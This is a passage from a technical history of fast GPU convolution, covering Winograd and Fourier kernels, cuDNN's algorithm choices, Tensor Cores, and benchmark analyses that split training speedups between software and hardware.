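The benchmark timed only 3×3 layers. Nervana found the same speedups in complete forward and backward passes of VGG, whose convolution layers are all 3×3. The gain would be smaller in the 50-layer ResNet, because Winograd's algorithm can't speed up its many 1×1 layers. If the 3×3 and 1×1 layers originally took equal time, making the 3×3 layers 2.5 times as fast would make the network only 1.4 times as fast.

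A threefold gain is also larger than the reduction in arithmetic from the Winograd algorithm with 2×2 output tiles. If the kernel ran at the speed Lavin and Gray had measured, 1.35 times the card's peak, a threefold gain would mean that cuDNN v4 ran at only 45% of peak. Larger tiles could also explain the gain, since Lavin and Gray had expected F(4×4, 3×3) to be even faster.

Nervana also trained AlexNet with Winograd and with direct convolution, and reported that the network converged in exactly the same way with both. This was a useful check on rounding error because it covered a whole training run instead of a single layer. But only three of AlexNet's five convolution layers have 3×3 filters, so VGG, with 16 such layers in a row, would have been a harder test.

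### How much speed was left

The 60% was not a fundamental limit. In 2020 Yan and colleagues wrote a kernel for the same F(2×2, 3×3) algorithm that kept a V100's arithmetic units up to 93% busy in its main loop, according to Nvidia's profiler, which also counts the work of the transforms. Over the 3×3 layers of ResNet, the kernel was on average 1.5 times as fast as cuDNN's Winograd kernel on the V100 and almost twice as fast on an RTX 2070, from the next generation, Turing. Across both cards it averaged 1.99 times the speed of cuDNN's GEMM-based convolution, close to the algorithm's theoretical maximum of 2.25.

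Yan and colleagues doubled the number of filters per thread block to 64, so the kernel loads and transforms each tile half as often. This takes 253 of the 255 registers available to each thread. To stay within that limit, they packed the 16 yes-or-no values that mark which pixels of a tile lie outside the image into one register. The instruction for this wasn't available in CUDA C or PTX, so they wrote their own assembler for Volta and Turing, much as Gray had done for Maxwell.

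The assembler also let them change instruction timing. On the RTX 2070, placing eight multiply-adds between loads from main memory, instead of two, made the main loop up to 1.24 times as fast. Removing a flag that regularly signaled the scheduler to switch to a different warp gained about another 10%, because each switch takes an extra cycle and disables the register reuse cache.

The last 3×3 layers of ResNet have 7×7 outputs, which 2×2 tiles can't cover evenly. The kernel computes an 8×8 output and discards the extra row and column, so the reduction in multiplications drops from a factor of 2.25 to 1.72. Lavin and Gray's benchmark avoided this loss because it used VGG, whose layers all have even widths.

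## How Nvidia's cuDNN took in the fast algorithms, and what Tensor Cores changed

In April 2016, a month after Nervana released its Winograd kernels, Nvidia announced its own at a conference as part of cuDNN 5. The library had added convolution by Fourier transform the year before. Most researchers got both algorithms from cuDNN rather than from the specialists who had first made them fast, because the popular frameworks already used cuDNN for convolutions.

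### From matrix multiplication to Winograd

Version 2 of cuDNN, from early 2015, was the first to offer a choice of methods. NVIDIA named four algorithms for the forward pass, but one of them, direct convolution, was only a placeholder. The other three all used matrix multiplication, so r stayed at 1:

- Implicit GEMM is the method of cuDNN 1.0, which unrolls the image on the chip and needs no workspace.
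- A second version of implicit GEMM looks up precomputed indices, much like the offset table in Lavin's maxDNN.
- Explicit GEMM writes the whole unrolled matrix to main memory, as Caffe did.

The methods that reduce the arithmetic arrived over the next year and a half:

| cuDNN version | Date | New method | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | July 2015 | Fourier transform | all three |
| 4 | early 2016 | Fourier transform with tiles | forward and data-gradient, later also weight-gradient |
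| 5 | April 2016 | fused Winograd | forward and data-gradient |
| 5.1 | mid-2016 | non-fused Winograd | forward and data-gradient, later also weight-gradient |

NVIDIA (2015) reported that version 3 of cuDNN trained AlexNet twice as fast as version 2 on the same Titan X. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA @ ICML 2015* (2015), the release had routines optimised for Maxwell cards, for both Fourier and ordinary convolution. The ordinary routines probably contributed a good deal to the speedup. In Lavin and Gray's test on VGG, version 3 reached 91% of the card's peak with 64 images, whereas a release candidate of version 2 had reached 33% to 58% on AlexNet. The networks and cards differ, and cuDNN may have used Fourier transforms on some VGG layers. Still, Nvidia seems to have closed most of the gap to Gray's direct kernels within a year.

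Like Lavin and Gray's kernel, the fused Winograd method in NVIDIA's *Optimizing Recurrent Neural Networks in cuDNN 5* (2016) uses F(2×2, 3×3) and keeps the transformed tiles on the chip. It doesn't cover the weight-gradient pass, which limits the gain in training. If the three passes take equal time, doubling the speed of the other two makes the whole step only 1.5 times as fast.

The non-fused method runs the transforms and the multiplication as separate kernels that exchange data through main memory. This takes extra time and workspace, but it allows the larger tiles of F(4×4, 3×3), which cut the multiplications by a factor of 4. NVIDIA's *cuDNN 5.1 delivers 2.7x Faster Training of Networks with 3x3 Convolutions* attributes the speedup in its title to a "new Winograd convolution algorithm", almost certainly the non-fused one, but doesn't specify the baseline.

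Some outside work also entered the library more directly. The acknowledgments in NVIDIA's *cuDNN Developer Guide* for version 7.6.5 list the University of Tennessee, where MAGMA was developed; the University of California, Berkeley, where Caffe was developed; and Facebook AI Research in New York. The last entry probably refers to Facebook's Fourier code.

### How a program picks an algorithm

No single method is best for every layer. The table below shows this for two 3×3 layers of ResNet on a V100, a data-centre card from 2017, with 128 images per minibatch. The times are calculated from measurements by Yan and colleagues and are relative to the fastest method in cuDNN 7.6.1 for each layer.

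| Method | Time, 64 channels, 56×56 outputs | Workspace (MB) | Time, 512 channels, 7×7 outputs | Workspace (MB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Implicit GEMM | 2.2 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Implicit GEMM, precomputed indices | 1.6 | under 1 | 2.4 | under 1 |
| Explicit GEMM | 3.9 | 882 | 2.7 | 110 |
| Fourier | 1.9 | 396 | 4.0 | 729 |
| Fourier with tiles | 1.5 | 153 | 10.9 | 1,632 |
| Fused Winograd | 1.0 | small | 2.7 | small |
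| Non-fused Winograd | 1.6 | 442 | 1.0 | 108 |

A user who always chose fused Winograd would get the best speed on the first layer but take 2.7 times as long as necessary on the second. A memory limit of 100 MB would also slow the second layer by a factor of 2.4, because non-fused Winograd needs 8 MB more than that.

NVIDIA's *Choosing Convolution Algo in cuDNN v2* describes how a program makes this choice:

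1. The program describes the layer and asks cuDNN for a suggestion. It can ask for the fastest algorithm regardless of memory, or for the fastest within a given workspace limit.
2. It asks how much workspace that algorithm needs for a layer of this shape.
3. It allocates the memory.
4. It calls the convolution function with the algorithm and the workspace. If the workspace is too small, the function returns an error.

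The suggestion in step 1 comes from a heuristic, a set of built-in rules, so it takes almost no time but can be wrong. In its post, Nvidia calls the suggestion non-binding and recommends timing every algorithm as the most accurate way to choose. A training run repeats the same layers hundreds of thousands of times, so a few slow trials at the start add little to the total time. Facebook's autotuner had used the same approach for its Fourier transforms in 2014.

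The heuristic sometimes chose a slow algorithm. This is probably why cuDNN 3 switched to a slow Fourier method in Lavin and Gray's test. In 2018, NVIDIA's *cuDNN Release Notes* listed a known issue in version 7.1.3, in which the heuristic chose a slow algorithm for fp16 data on Volta cards and left their Tensor Cores unused.

Frameworks hid most of these steps from their users. Theano's "guess_once" setting followed cuDNN's heuristic, while "time_once" timed every algorithm the first time a layer ran and kept the fastest. Both took the available memory into account. Apache MXNet stored its choice under a key made from the layer's settings and its input and output shapes, so it could reuse the result for identical layers.

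A researcher could therefore benefit from Winograd's algorithm by changing one setting, without knowing about hardware details such as register banks. But Theano's forward pass used a low-memory method by default, so users who didn't change the setting could miss the faster algorithms. Users also had to wait for their framework to support each new cuDNN version. Theano 0.8.1, for example, worked only with versions 3 and 4.

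The default backward methods were also not deterministic. Many threads add their results to the same weight gradient in whatever order they finish, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. Theano offered a slower deterministic option for users who needed to repeat a run exactly.

In April 2016, Soumith Chintala estimated in *DeepMark* (soumith, 2016) that convolutional networks had become 4 to 10 times as fast across all frameworks in two years. He credited the combination of Fourier transforms, Winograd's algorithm and faster hardware.

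### Tensor Cores and the value of saved arithmetic

The V100 was the first card of Nvidia's Volta generation and the first with Tensor Cores, units built just for small matrix multiply-adds. In each clock cycle, a Tensor Core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of fp16 numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 64 multiply-adds, compared with one for an ordinary core. The V100 has 5,120 ordinary cores and 640 Tensor Cores, so its peak is 15.7 TFLOPS for fp32 arithmetic on the ordinary cores and 125 TFLOPS on the Tensor Cores, eight times as much.

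F(2×2, 3×3) saves a factor of 2.25. On the ordinary cores, even a perfect Winograd kernel would reach only 35 effective TFLOPS. A direct kernel on the Tensor Cores exceeds that as soon as it reaches 28% of their peak, and it exceeds a perfect F(4×4, 3×3) kernel at 50%. (The ordinary cores can also process fp16 numbers at twice the fp32 rate. That narrows the gap in peak speed to a factor of four, which is still more than 2.25.)

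Winograd's multiplication step consists of matrix multiplications, so it can also run on Tensor Cores, but the transforms then take a larger share of the time. In Yan and colleagues' fused kernel, each thread does 32 additions to transform a tile for every 1,024 multiply-adds, which adds about 3% to the work. If Tensor Cores did the multiply-adds eight times as fast and the ordinary cores still did the additions, the transform would take a quarter as long as the multiplication.

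For the non-fused method, the main problem is memory traffic. Yan and colleagues give a simple model of its run time. For each pixel in each input channel, with K filters and as many input channels, the times for direct convolution and for F(4×4, 3×3) are

$$t_{direct} = \frac{18K}{P} \qquad t_{Winograd} = \frac{18K}{4P} + \frac{6.5\,b}{B}$$

P is the peak speed, b the number of bytes per number and B the memory bandwidth, which is 900 GB per second on the V100. The 6.5 counts the numbers that the transforms move. The program reads one pixel and writes 2.25 transformed numbers, and after the multiplication it reads 2.25 products and writes one output. Putting in the V100's two peaks gives these speedups over direct convolution:

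| Filters and channels | Ordinary cores, fp32 | Tensor Cores, fp16 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

With 256 filters, the transforms take 28% of the time on the ordinary cores and 61% with the Tensor Cores, even though fp16 halves the transforms' memory traffic. With 64 filters, Winograd's method becomes slower than direct convolution. The model somewhat favors Winograd's method because it leaves out the memory traffic of the multiplication step, which at Tensor Core speed and 256 filters takes about as long as the multiplication.

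Tensor Cores reduced the benefit of Winograd's algorithm, but the model still predicts that it saves time in large layers, and measurements support this. Jordà, Valero-Lara and Peña (2019), in *Performance Evaluation of cuDNN Convolution Algorithms on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, timed cuDNN 7.1 on 602 layer configurations from five well-known networks. In fp16, the fastest method was non-fused Winograd on Tensor Cores for most of the 3×3 layers and implicit GEMM on Tensor Cores for most of the rest.

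Tensor Cores had a larger effect on the choice of methods. In fp32, Jordà and colleagues could use every algorithm in the library, and one of the two Winograd versions was fastest in 75% of the 3×3 configurations. Fourier methods were often fastest with 5×5 filters and large minibatches. In fp16, cuDNN 7.1 offered only non-fused Winograd and the two kinds of implicit GEMM, which ruled out Fourier methods and fused Winograd. Only non-fused Winograd and one of the implicit GEMMs could use Tensor Cores.

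For 1×1 layers with at least 32 images, Tensor Cores were always the fastest option, but they were on average only 1.2 times as fast as the next best. Memory bandwidth is part of the reason the gain was small. In fp16, a 1×1 layer with 256 channels and 256 filters does 128 FLOPs for each byte read or written, and the Tensor Cores need 139 to run at full speed. cuDNN also had to rearrange the data before and after the convolution, because its Tensor Core kernel required each pixel's channels to be stored next to each other.

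The speedup for whole networks was much smaller than the increase in peak speed. The V100's Tensor Core peak is almost 12 times the fp32 peak of the P100, the data-centre card of the previous generation, but NVIDIA advertised that cuDNN 7.5 trained the 50-layer ResNet up to three times as fast on a V100 as on a P100.

### Why fp16 limits the tile size

Tensor Cores on Volta accept only fp16 inputs, which makes rounding a bigger problem for Winograd's method. Lavin and Gray's fp16 version rounded only the stored data. On Tensor Cores, the program also has to round the transformed tiles to fp16 before it multiplies them.

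The transforms also enlarge the numbers. In F(4×4, 3×3), the data transform can make a value up to 100 times as large as the largest pixel in the tile. The largest fp16 number is 65,504, so inputs above 655 can overflow. Larger tiles lose even more accuracy, as Lohia's fp16 tests with 6×6 output tiles showed. Direct convolution on Tensor Cores avoids this problem because it multiplies the original numbers and can add up the products in fp32.

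### Speed left in Nvidia's own library

cuDNN still had room to improve three years after it adopted the Winograd algorithm. In fp32, Yan and colleagues' hand-written Winograd kernel was up to 2.65 times as fast as the fused Winograd kernel in cuDNN 7.6.1 on an RTX 2070, and up to 2.13 times as fast on a V100.

Both maximum speedups come from the ResNet layers with 512 channels and 7×7 outputs. With 512 filters, cuDNN's smaller blocks load and transform every tile 16 times, compared with eight times in Yan and colleagues' kernel. The gains were larger on the RTX 2070 because it has less shared memory. Each of its multiprocessors can hold only one of cuDNN's thread blocks, compared with two on a V100, so it has less other work to switch to while it waits for data.

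But a user of cuDNN would not have run fused Winograd on those layers, because the library's non-fused method was much faster. The comparison looks different against whichever cuDNN algorithm was best for each layer. These are the speedups of the hand-written kernel with 128 images:

| Layer | V100, over fused Winograd | V100, over best cuDNN method | RTX 2070, over fused Winograd | RTX 2070, over best cuDNN method |
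|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 channels, 56×56 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 128 channels, 28×28 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| 256 channels, 14×14 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.08 |
| 512 channels, 7×7 | 1.97 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 0.70 |

The hand-written kernel clearly beat the library as a whole only on the first layer. It lost on the last layer because the non-fused method uses F(4×4, 3×3), which needs much less arithmetic. These results fit Yan and colleagues' model, which puts the crossover between the two methods at about 129 filters on a V100. The model also suggests that a fused kernel for F(4×4, 3×3) could be faster, because it would combine the larger saving in arithmetic with low memory traffic. However, its 36 matrices of running totals would be even harder to fit on the chip.

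### Which algorithms are still in use

Winograd and Fourier convolution have stayed in the library. NVIDIA's *cuDNN Release Notes* for version 8.9.5, from 2023, mention both and state that neither supports graph capture, which records a series of kernel launches and replays them as a unit, saving time when the individual kernels are short. Version 2.7 of MindSpore, Huawei's framework, lets users choose any of the four methods: Fourier convolution with or without tiles, and fused or non-fused Winograd. Fu and colleagues found in 2026 that Fourier convolution can still be the best choice in fp32.

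Nvidia's focus has moved away from fast convolution algorithms. In 2026, Nvidia's developer blog posts about cuDNN covered image generation and mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their many sub-networks. For mixture-of-experts models, Nvidia promoted fused kernels, which raise e by accessing main memory less often but don't change the amount of arithmetic.

Fourier transforms save the most arithmetic in sequence models with very long filters. If a sequence and its filter each have 8,192 numbers, and each output depends only on earlier inputs, direct convolution needs about 67 million FLOPs. A Fourier program pads both to 16,384 numbers to prevent wrap-around, then uses about 1.8 million FLOPs for three transforms and the products. Each channel in these models usually has its own filter, so the program can't sum over channels and share one inverse transform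 among them, but the ratio r is still about 38. Doubling the length nearly doubles r.

*FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) runs the Fourier transform on Tensor Cores by expressing it as matrix multiplications. A transform of 4,096 numbers, for instance, can be split into three rounds of multiplication by a 16×16 matrix. This takes about 384 FLOPs per number, 6.4 times the 60 of an ordinary FFT, but it can still be worthwhile on an A100, whose Tensor Cores have 16 times the peak speed of its ordinary cores. Together with fused kernels that keep more of the data on the chip, the method made long convolutions up to 7.93 times as fast as PyTorch's FFT convolution. FlashFFTConv accepts a lower r to use a higher P, whereas Lavin and Gray had accepted a lower e to get a higher r.

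### Kernels written by AI systems

Language models can now do some of the work that Gray did by hand. In May 2025, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang at Stanford described a system in which models proposed optimisations in plain language, turned them into CUDA code and kept the fastest versions. One test case was the first layer of AlexNet, with 96 filters of 11×11 and a minibatch of 100. The first kernel ran at a fifth of the speed of PyTorch's fp32 convolution on an L40S card. After 13 rounds, the system had produced a kernel 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

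That kernel converts the data to fp16 and multiplies it on Tensor Cores, so part of the gain probably came from lower precision. The kernel was also tuned for a single layer shape, while a library has to handle thousands.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel that Google already used to train its Gemini models. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's engineers had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

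## How much of the speedup came from kernels and how much from new chips

In 2016, replacing a Maxwell Titan X with a Pascal one and switching from Torch's own convolution code to cuDNN 5.1 made training the 16-layer VGG 4.6 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the software accounts for about 70% of that gain. Over the longer step from a Kepler chip to a Pascal one, the software's share is closer to half. Both shares depend heavily on the starting software and chip.

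### The same card with better software

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the kernels is to keep the chip fixed. Soumith Chintala timed several libraries on a single Maxwell Titan X. The baselines in this table are the convolution kernels that Torch and Caffe used without cuDNN, both of which unroll the images and call GEMM. The minibatch is 64 images for VGG-A, the 11-layer version of VGG, and 128 for the other networks. The times cover the forward and backward passes.

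| Network | Baseline (ms) | Best fp32 (ms) | Best fp16 (ms) | Gain in fp32 | Extra gain from fp16 | Total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 342 (Torch) | 81 | 71 | 4.2 | 1.14 | 4.8 |
| OverFeat (fast) | 878 (Torch) | 211 | 176 | 4.2 | 1.20 | 5.0 |
| VGG-A | 1,105 (Torch) | 320 | 254 | 3.5 | 1.26 | 4.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 1,935 (Caffe) | 270 | 230 | 7.2 | 1.17 | 8.4 |

The best AlexNet times come from cuDNN 4, and the best times for all the other networks come from Nervana's library. Most of the gain remains without fp16, which these libraries use only for storing data, to reduce memory traffic.

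Effective throughput helps explain where the rest of the speedup came from. In the GitHub discussion *Intel are CPU magicians. But there's no one weird trick* (soumith, 2015), one participant counted 618 billion FLOPs for the three passes of AlexNet over 128 images. The counts for OverFeat and VGG-A come from the layer sizes in Caffe2's *convnet_benchmarks.py*, which times the same networks. GoogLeNet's count comes from its budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image.

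| Network | FLOPs per step (billions) | Baseline (effective TFLOPS) | Best fp32 (effective TFLOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 618 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| OverFeat (fast) | 2,150 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| VGG-A | 2,920 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 1,150 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The card peaks at 6.6 TFLOPS. OverFeat and VGG-A ran well above that, so part of their gain must have come from algorithms that do less arithmetic. GoogLeNet stayed below the peak, and its gain is the largest mainly because the baseline, Caffe's kernels, reached only 9% of peak on it. Those kernels were probably slow there because they process one image at a time and GoogLeNet has many small layers.

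For VGG-A, older copies of the benchmark let us separate the steps. Nervana's fp32 kernels took 590 milliseconds in a 2015 copy of soumith's tables, preserved in AMD's fork of the repository. That corresponds to about 5 TFLOPS, a plausible speed for direct convolution in assembly. The final table lists 320 milliseconds for the same library on the same card. The total speedup of 4.4x is therefore the product of three factors: 1.9x from better direct kernels, 1.8x from the next version of the library and 1.3x from fp16.

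The drop from 590 to 320 milliseconds seems to come from Winograd's algorithm. OverFeat, which has 83% of its convolution arithmetic in 3×3 layers, sped up by a similar factor of 1.9. AlexNet has 57% in such layers and sped up by a factor of only 1.16. AlexNet's 13×13 outputs also don't divide evenly into Winograd tiles, as OverFeat's 12×12 outputs do.

Fourier transforms helped more with large filters than with small ones. On the same card, the speedup from fbfft ranged from nothing to almost fivefold. It took 104 milliseconds on AlexNet, 3.3 times as fast as Torch's own kernels. On VGG-A, which has only 3×3 filters, it took 1,092 milliseconds, 1% faster than Torch but slightly slower than Caffe's unrolling code, which took 1,068. On the five single layers in the same benchmark, four of which have filters of 7×7 or larger, fbfft was 4.8 times as fast as Caffe.

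cuDNN improved on both networks. AlexNet took 231 milliseconds with the second release, 96 with the third and 81 with the fourth. For VGG-A the times were 1,099, 615 and 529. The first step on AlexNet, a factor of 2.4, supports the doubling that NVIDIA advertised for cuDNN 3 on one Titan X.

Small differences between versions are less reliable. In soumith's tables, GoogLeNet ran 9% slower in fp32 with the fourth release than with the third, while Caffe2 ran 8% faster with the same upgrade on a Titan X. The two programs may have used different convolution algorithms.

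### Splitting a speedup in two

Justin Johnson, posting as jcjohnson, changed both the software and the card. These are the times for the 16-layer VGG in Torch, with 16 images per minibatch:

| Card | Torch's own kernels (ms) | cuDNN 5.1 (ms) | Gain from software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maxwell Titan X | 588 | 193 | 3.05 |
| Pascal Titan X | 359 | 129 | 2.79 |
| Gain from the card | 1.64 | 1.50 | |

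The total speedup from the top left to the bottom right is 4.6. How much of the saved time is credited to each change depends on which comes first. If the user changes the card first, the card and the software each save 230 milliseconds, or half the total. If the software comes first, it saves 396 milliseconds, or 86% of the total, and the card saves only 64. Each change saves less when it comes second because there is less time left to save.

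Logarithms avoid most of this problem. Speedups multiply, so their logarithms add up, and doubling the speed counts the same whether a step starts at 600 milliseconds or at 200. If the software makes training s times as fast and the hardware makes it h times as fast, then

$$\text{software share} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln s + \ln h}$$

Upgrading the software first gives a software speedup (s) of 3.05 and a hardware speedup (h) of 1.50, so software's share of the total speedup, on a log scale, is 1.116 / 1.521 = 73%. Upgrading the card first gives an s of 2.79 and an h of 1.64, and the share is 67%. The shares differ because cuDNN sped up the Maxwell card slightly more than the Pascal card. Neither order is more correct, and the average is 70%.

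The 50-layer ResNet took 385 milliseconds without cuDNN and 160 with it on the Maxwell card, and 247 and 104 on the Pascal card. The total speedup is 3.7, and the software's share is 67% or 66%, depending on which card is used to measure it. Across all nine networks that Johnson timed both ways, the share ranges from 61% to 74%. (AlexNet isn't among them because Torch's own code couldn't run its grouped convolutions.) The share is lowest for the 200-layer ResNet, which for some reason ran more slowly on the Maxwell card with cuDNN 5.1 than with 5.0.

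The estimate of the speedup from new chips seems solid. DMLC's *MXNet Pascal Titan X benchmark* (2016) used a different framework, with cuDNN fixed at version 5.0.5, and found the Pascal card 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the Maxwell one. This is close to Johnson's range of 1.47 to 1.60 with cuDNN.

The times without cuDNN are less reliable. Johnson tested the two Titans in different computers, and later added a GTX 1080 Ti in a third. This card has as many cores as the Pascal Titan X, and with cuDNN 5.1 its times were within 6% of the Titan's. Without cuDNN, it took 20% longer on the 18-layer ResNet. The CPU or the newer CUDA release may be responsible, since Torch's own code launches many small kernels and so depends more on the rest of the system. A 20% error in one of the two intermediate times for VGG would move the software's share of the speedup by about 12 percentage points, twice as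 much as the order in which the changes are counted.

### A sign of Winograd's share

Johnson also timed older versions of cuDNN on the Maxwell card. The 16-layer VGG became 1.76 times as fast from version 4.0 to 5.1, over the two releases that added Winograd's algorithm. On a logarithmic scale, that is half of VGG's total gain from software. The 34-layer ResNet, whose layers are almost all 3×3, became 1.45 times as fast, while the 50-layer version, which has many 1×1 layers, became only 1.12 times as fast.

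The separate passes of VGG fit this explanation too:

| cuDNN version | Forward (ms) | Backward (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4.0 | 112 | 227 |
| 5.0 | 76 | 186 |
| 5.1 | 62 | 130 |

The Winograd kernel in version 5.0 covered only the forward and data-gradient passes. If the data-gradient pass sped up as much as the forward pass did (1.48 times) and the weight-gradient pass stayed the same, the backward time should have fallen by a factor of 1.19, which is close to the actual 1.22. In version 5.1 the backward passes gained more than the forward pass, which suggests that the weight-gradient pass had a faster algorithm by then.

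Still, the factor of 1.76 is only a rough indication of how much Winograd's algorithm contributed. According to NVIDIA, cuDNN 5 also added support for Pascal cards, new fp16 routines and tiled Fourier transforms for three-dimensional data. None of these should affect fp32 convolutions of images on a Maxwell card, but a release with so many changes may well have included faster direct kernels. And cuDNN 4 already had tiled Fourier transforms for images, so on some layers Winograd's algorithm may have replaced another fast method. In that case the factor understates the algorithm's advantage over direct convolution.

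The companies' own figures for Winograd are higher. Nervana's announcement, reposted by MaryT_Intel, said it trained two to three times as fast as cuDNN v4. In soumith's final table, the ratio on VGG-A was 1.65 in fp32 and 1.85 in fp16. NVIDIA said cuDNN 5.1 trained 3×3 networks 2.7 times as fast, but didn't name a baseline. Johnson's largest speedup from version 4.0 to 5.1 on the same card was 1.86 times, on the 19-layer VGG. Also switching to the Pascal Titan X raises that to 2.8 times, and the combined speedup for the 16-layer VGG is 2.6 times. NVIDIA's figure may therefore include a change of card, but a slower baseline would also explain it.

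### From Kepler to Pascal

The two Titans are only 17 months apart, which favours software. Microway's *Deep Learning Benchmarks of NVIDIA Tesla P100 PCIe, Tesla K80* covers a longer hardware step with the library fixed at cuDNN 5.1. Microway, a company that builds GPU systems, ran the four networks from *convnet-benchmarks* on three generations of data-centre cards. These are the times in Torch:

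| Network | K80, one chip (Kepler) | M40 (Maxwell) | P100 (Pascal) | Speedup, K80 to P100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 171 | 79 | 44 | 3.9 |
| OverFeat | 379 | 182 | 107 | 3.5 |
| VGG-A | 743 | 400 | 222 | 3.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 914 | 433 | 247 | 3.7 |

Two new generations of hardware made training 3.3 to 3.9 times as fast without any change in the library, a much larger speedup than the 1.5-fold gain between the Titans.

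These times can be combined with soumith's because the M40 has the same number of Maxwell cores as the Titan X, 3,072, and both benchmarks used the same minibatch sizes. VGG-A took 1,105 milliseconds on the Titan X with Torch's own kernels and 400 milliseconds on the M40 with cuDNN 5.1, a software speedup of about 2.8 times. The hardware speedup was 3.3 times, so software's share of the total was 46%. The same calculation gives 52% for AlexNet, 53% for GoogLeNet and 55% for OverFeat.

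This estimate measures the software gain on Maxwell, which may differ from the gain on Kepler. Raw timings soumith posted in December 2014 allow a check for two networks. With Torch's own kernels, the convolution layers took 561 milliseconds for AlexNet and 1,692 for OverFeat on a K40, which is a Kepler card like the K80. Comparing these with the K80 times gives software gains of 3.3× and 4.5×, and shares of 47% and 54%. These figures are probably slight underestimates, because the K40 is somewhat faster than one K80 chip and the older times leave out the fully connected layers.

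AlexNet ran about 13 times as fast on the P100 with cuDNN 5.1 as on the K40 with Torch's own kernels, and OverFeat ran about 16 times as fast. The new kernels and the new chips each contributed a factor of roughly four.

### What counts as hardware

A K80 card has two chips, but Microway used only one. Microway noted that a user with two separate jobs could get about twice as much work out of the card. Measuring per card instead of per chip would halve the hardware gain on VGG-A to 1.7 and raise the software's share from 46% to 66%.

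A new chip can also raise e, the efficiency of the same kernels, so the hardware gain includes more than peak speed. VGG-A ran 1.8 times as fast on the P100 as on the M40. *Deep Learning on GPUs* (2016), an Nvidia slide deck, lists the M40 at 7 TFLOPS, and this version of the P100 peaks at 9.3, so peak speed rose by only a third. Memory bandwidth rose much more, from 288 GB per second to the 720 that Nvidia announced for the P100, so kernels that had been limited by memory bandwidth could keep more of the cores busy.

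The earlier move from Kepler to Maxwell similarly raised the efficiency of cuDNN's first release. But a new chip can also lower efficiency. The Pascal Titan X has 1.65 times the peak speed of the Maxwell Titan X, but with cuDNN 5.1 it ran VGG only 1.5 times as fast.

Hardware's 54% share of the VGG-A speedup is based on the measured 3.3-fold gain, which a user could have had by changing only the card. That makes it the better measure of how much new chips helped researchers. Counting only the increase in peak speed would lower hardware's share to 34%, because at boost clocks one K80 chip peaks at about 4.4 TFLOPS and this P100 at 9.3, a factor of 2.1.

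Programmers also tune kernels for particular chips, which blurs the line from the other side. According to a white paper by NVIDIA, cuDNN 3 took full advantage of the Maxwell architecture. The hardware gain between two cards therefore depends on the library that runs on both. Here are the AlexNet times on a K40 and a Maxwell Titan X:

| Software | K40 (ms) | Titan X (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
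| Torch's own kernels | 561 | 342 | 1.6 |
| cuda-convnet2 | 307 | 177 | 1.7 |
| cuDNN, October 2015 | over 200 | 96 | over 2.1 |

The first two K40 times cover only the convolution layers. Adding 10% for the fully connected layers would raise the speedups to about 1.8 and 1.9, still below the last row. The last pair comes from soumith's discussion, where the K40 figure is only approximate. Part of the Titan X's advantage in that row probably comes from tuning cuDNN for its Maxwell chip, so that part depended on both the software work and the new chip.

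### How slow baselines inflate the software gain

The estimates so far use Torch's or Caffe's own kernels as the baseline. Many researchers used these in 2014, but they weren't always the fastest available. On AlexNet, Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2 took 177 milliseconds on the Maxwell Titan X, about half as long as Torch's 342. The best fp16 time, 71 milliseconds, is 2.5 times as fast as cuda-convnet2, compared with 4.8 times as fast as Torch. The best fp32 time is 2.2 times as fast as cuda-convnet2.

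The software gain from cuda-convnet2 on the Titan X to cuDNN 5.1 on the M40 is 2.2-fold, which lowers the software's share of AlexNet's Kepler-to-Pascal speedup from 52% to 37%. The share falls further, to 30%, when the gain is measured on Kepler cards, for which Krizhevsky had tuned cuda-convnet2. The time there drops from 307 milliseconds on a K40 to 171 on one K80 chip, a gain of only 1.8-fold.

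For VGG-A, using Caffe's time as the baseline hardly changes the result. Caffe's kernels were the fastest alternative of the time at 1,068 milliseconds, while cuda-convnet2 took 1,229, longer than Torch's own kernels. Krizhevsky had written his kernels for AlexNet, so its 2014 software was already good, but nobody had yet done the same work for VGG.

A slow baseline can make a speedup look much larger. On a Titan Black, soumith's five test layers took 70,774 milliseconds with Theano's old convolution code and 1,178 with its experimental Fourier code. That is a 60-fold gain from software on the same card, but Torch users already had kernels that took 1,892 milliseconds.

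Frameworks could also slow down a good library. Microway linked all four of its frameworks to cuDNN 5.1, but VGG-A on the P100 took 222 milliseconds in Torch, 277 in TensorFlow, 393 in Caffe and 2,075 in Theano. The ninefold difference between Torch and Theano is larger than the hardware gain from Kepler to Pascal. Theano's low-memory default method may be one cause.

Hardware comparisons can also be wrong. Caffe2's script lists 552 milliseconds for VGG-A on a Titan X and 1,328 on an M40, both with cuDNN 4, although the two cards have the same number of cores and similar peak speeds. Microway's M40 took 400 milliseconds with the newer library. A better library can't explain a gap that large, so the M40 in the Caffe2 test was probably faulty or misconfigured. Using its result as the baseline would overstate the hardware gain by a factor of two or more.

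### The choice of dates

Software accounted for effectively all of the speedup between March 2015, when the Maxwell Titan X came out, and May 2016, when the first Pascal consumer card, the GTX 1080, came out. In that period, cuDNN went from its second release to its fourth, which made AlexNet 2.9 times as fast and VGG-A 2.1 times as fast on the same card.

Extending Johnson's comparison to the later V100 would cut the software's share of the speedup on the 50-layer ResNet from about 67% to about 33%. NVIDIA reported that a single V100 trained this network four times as fast as the previous generation, mostly because of its Tensor Cores. That gain didn't come purely from hardware, because it also needed new fp16 kernels.

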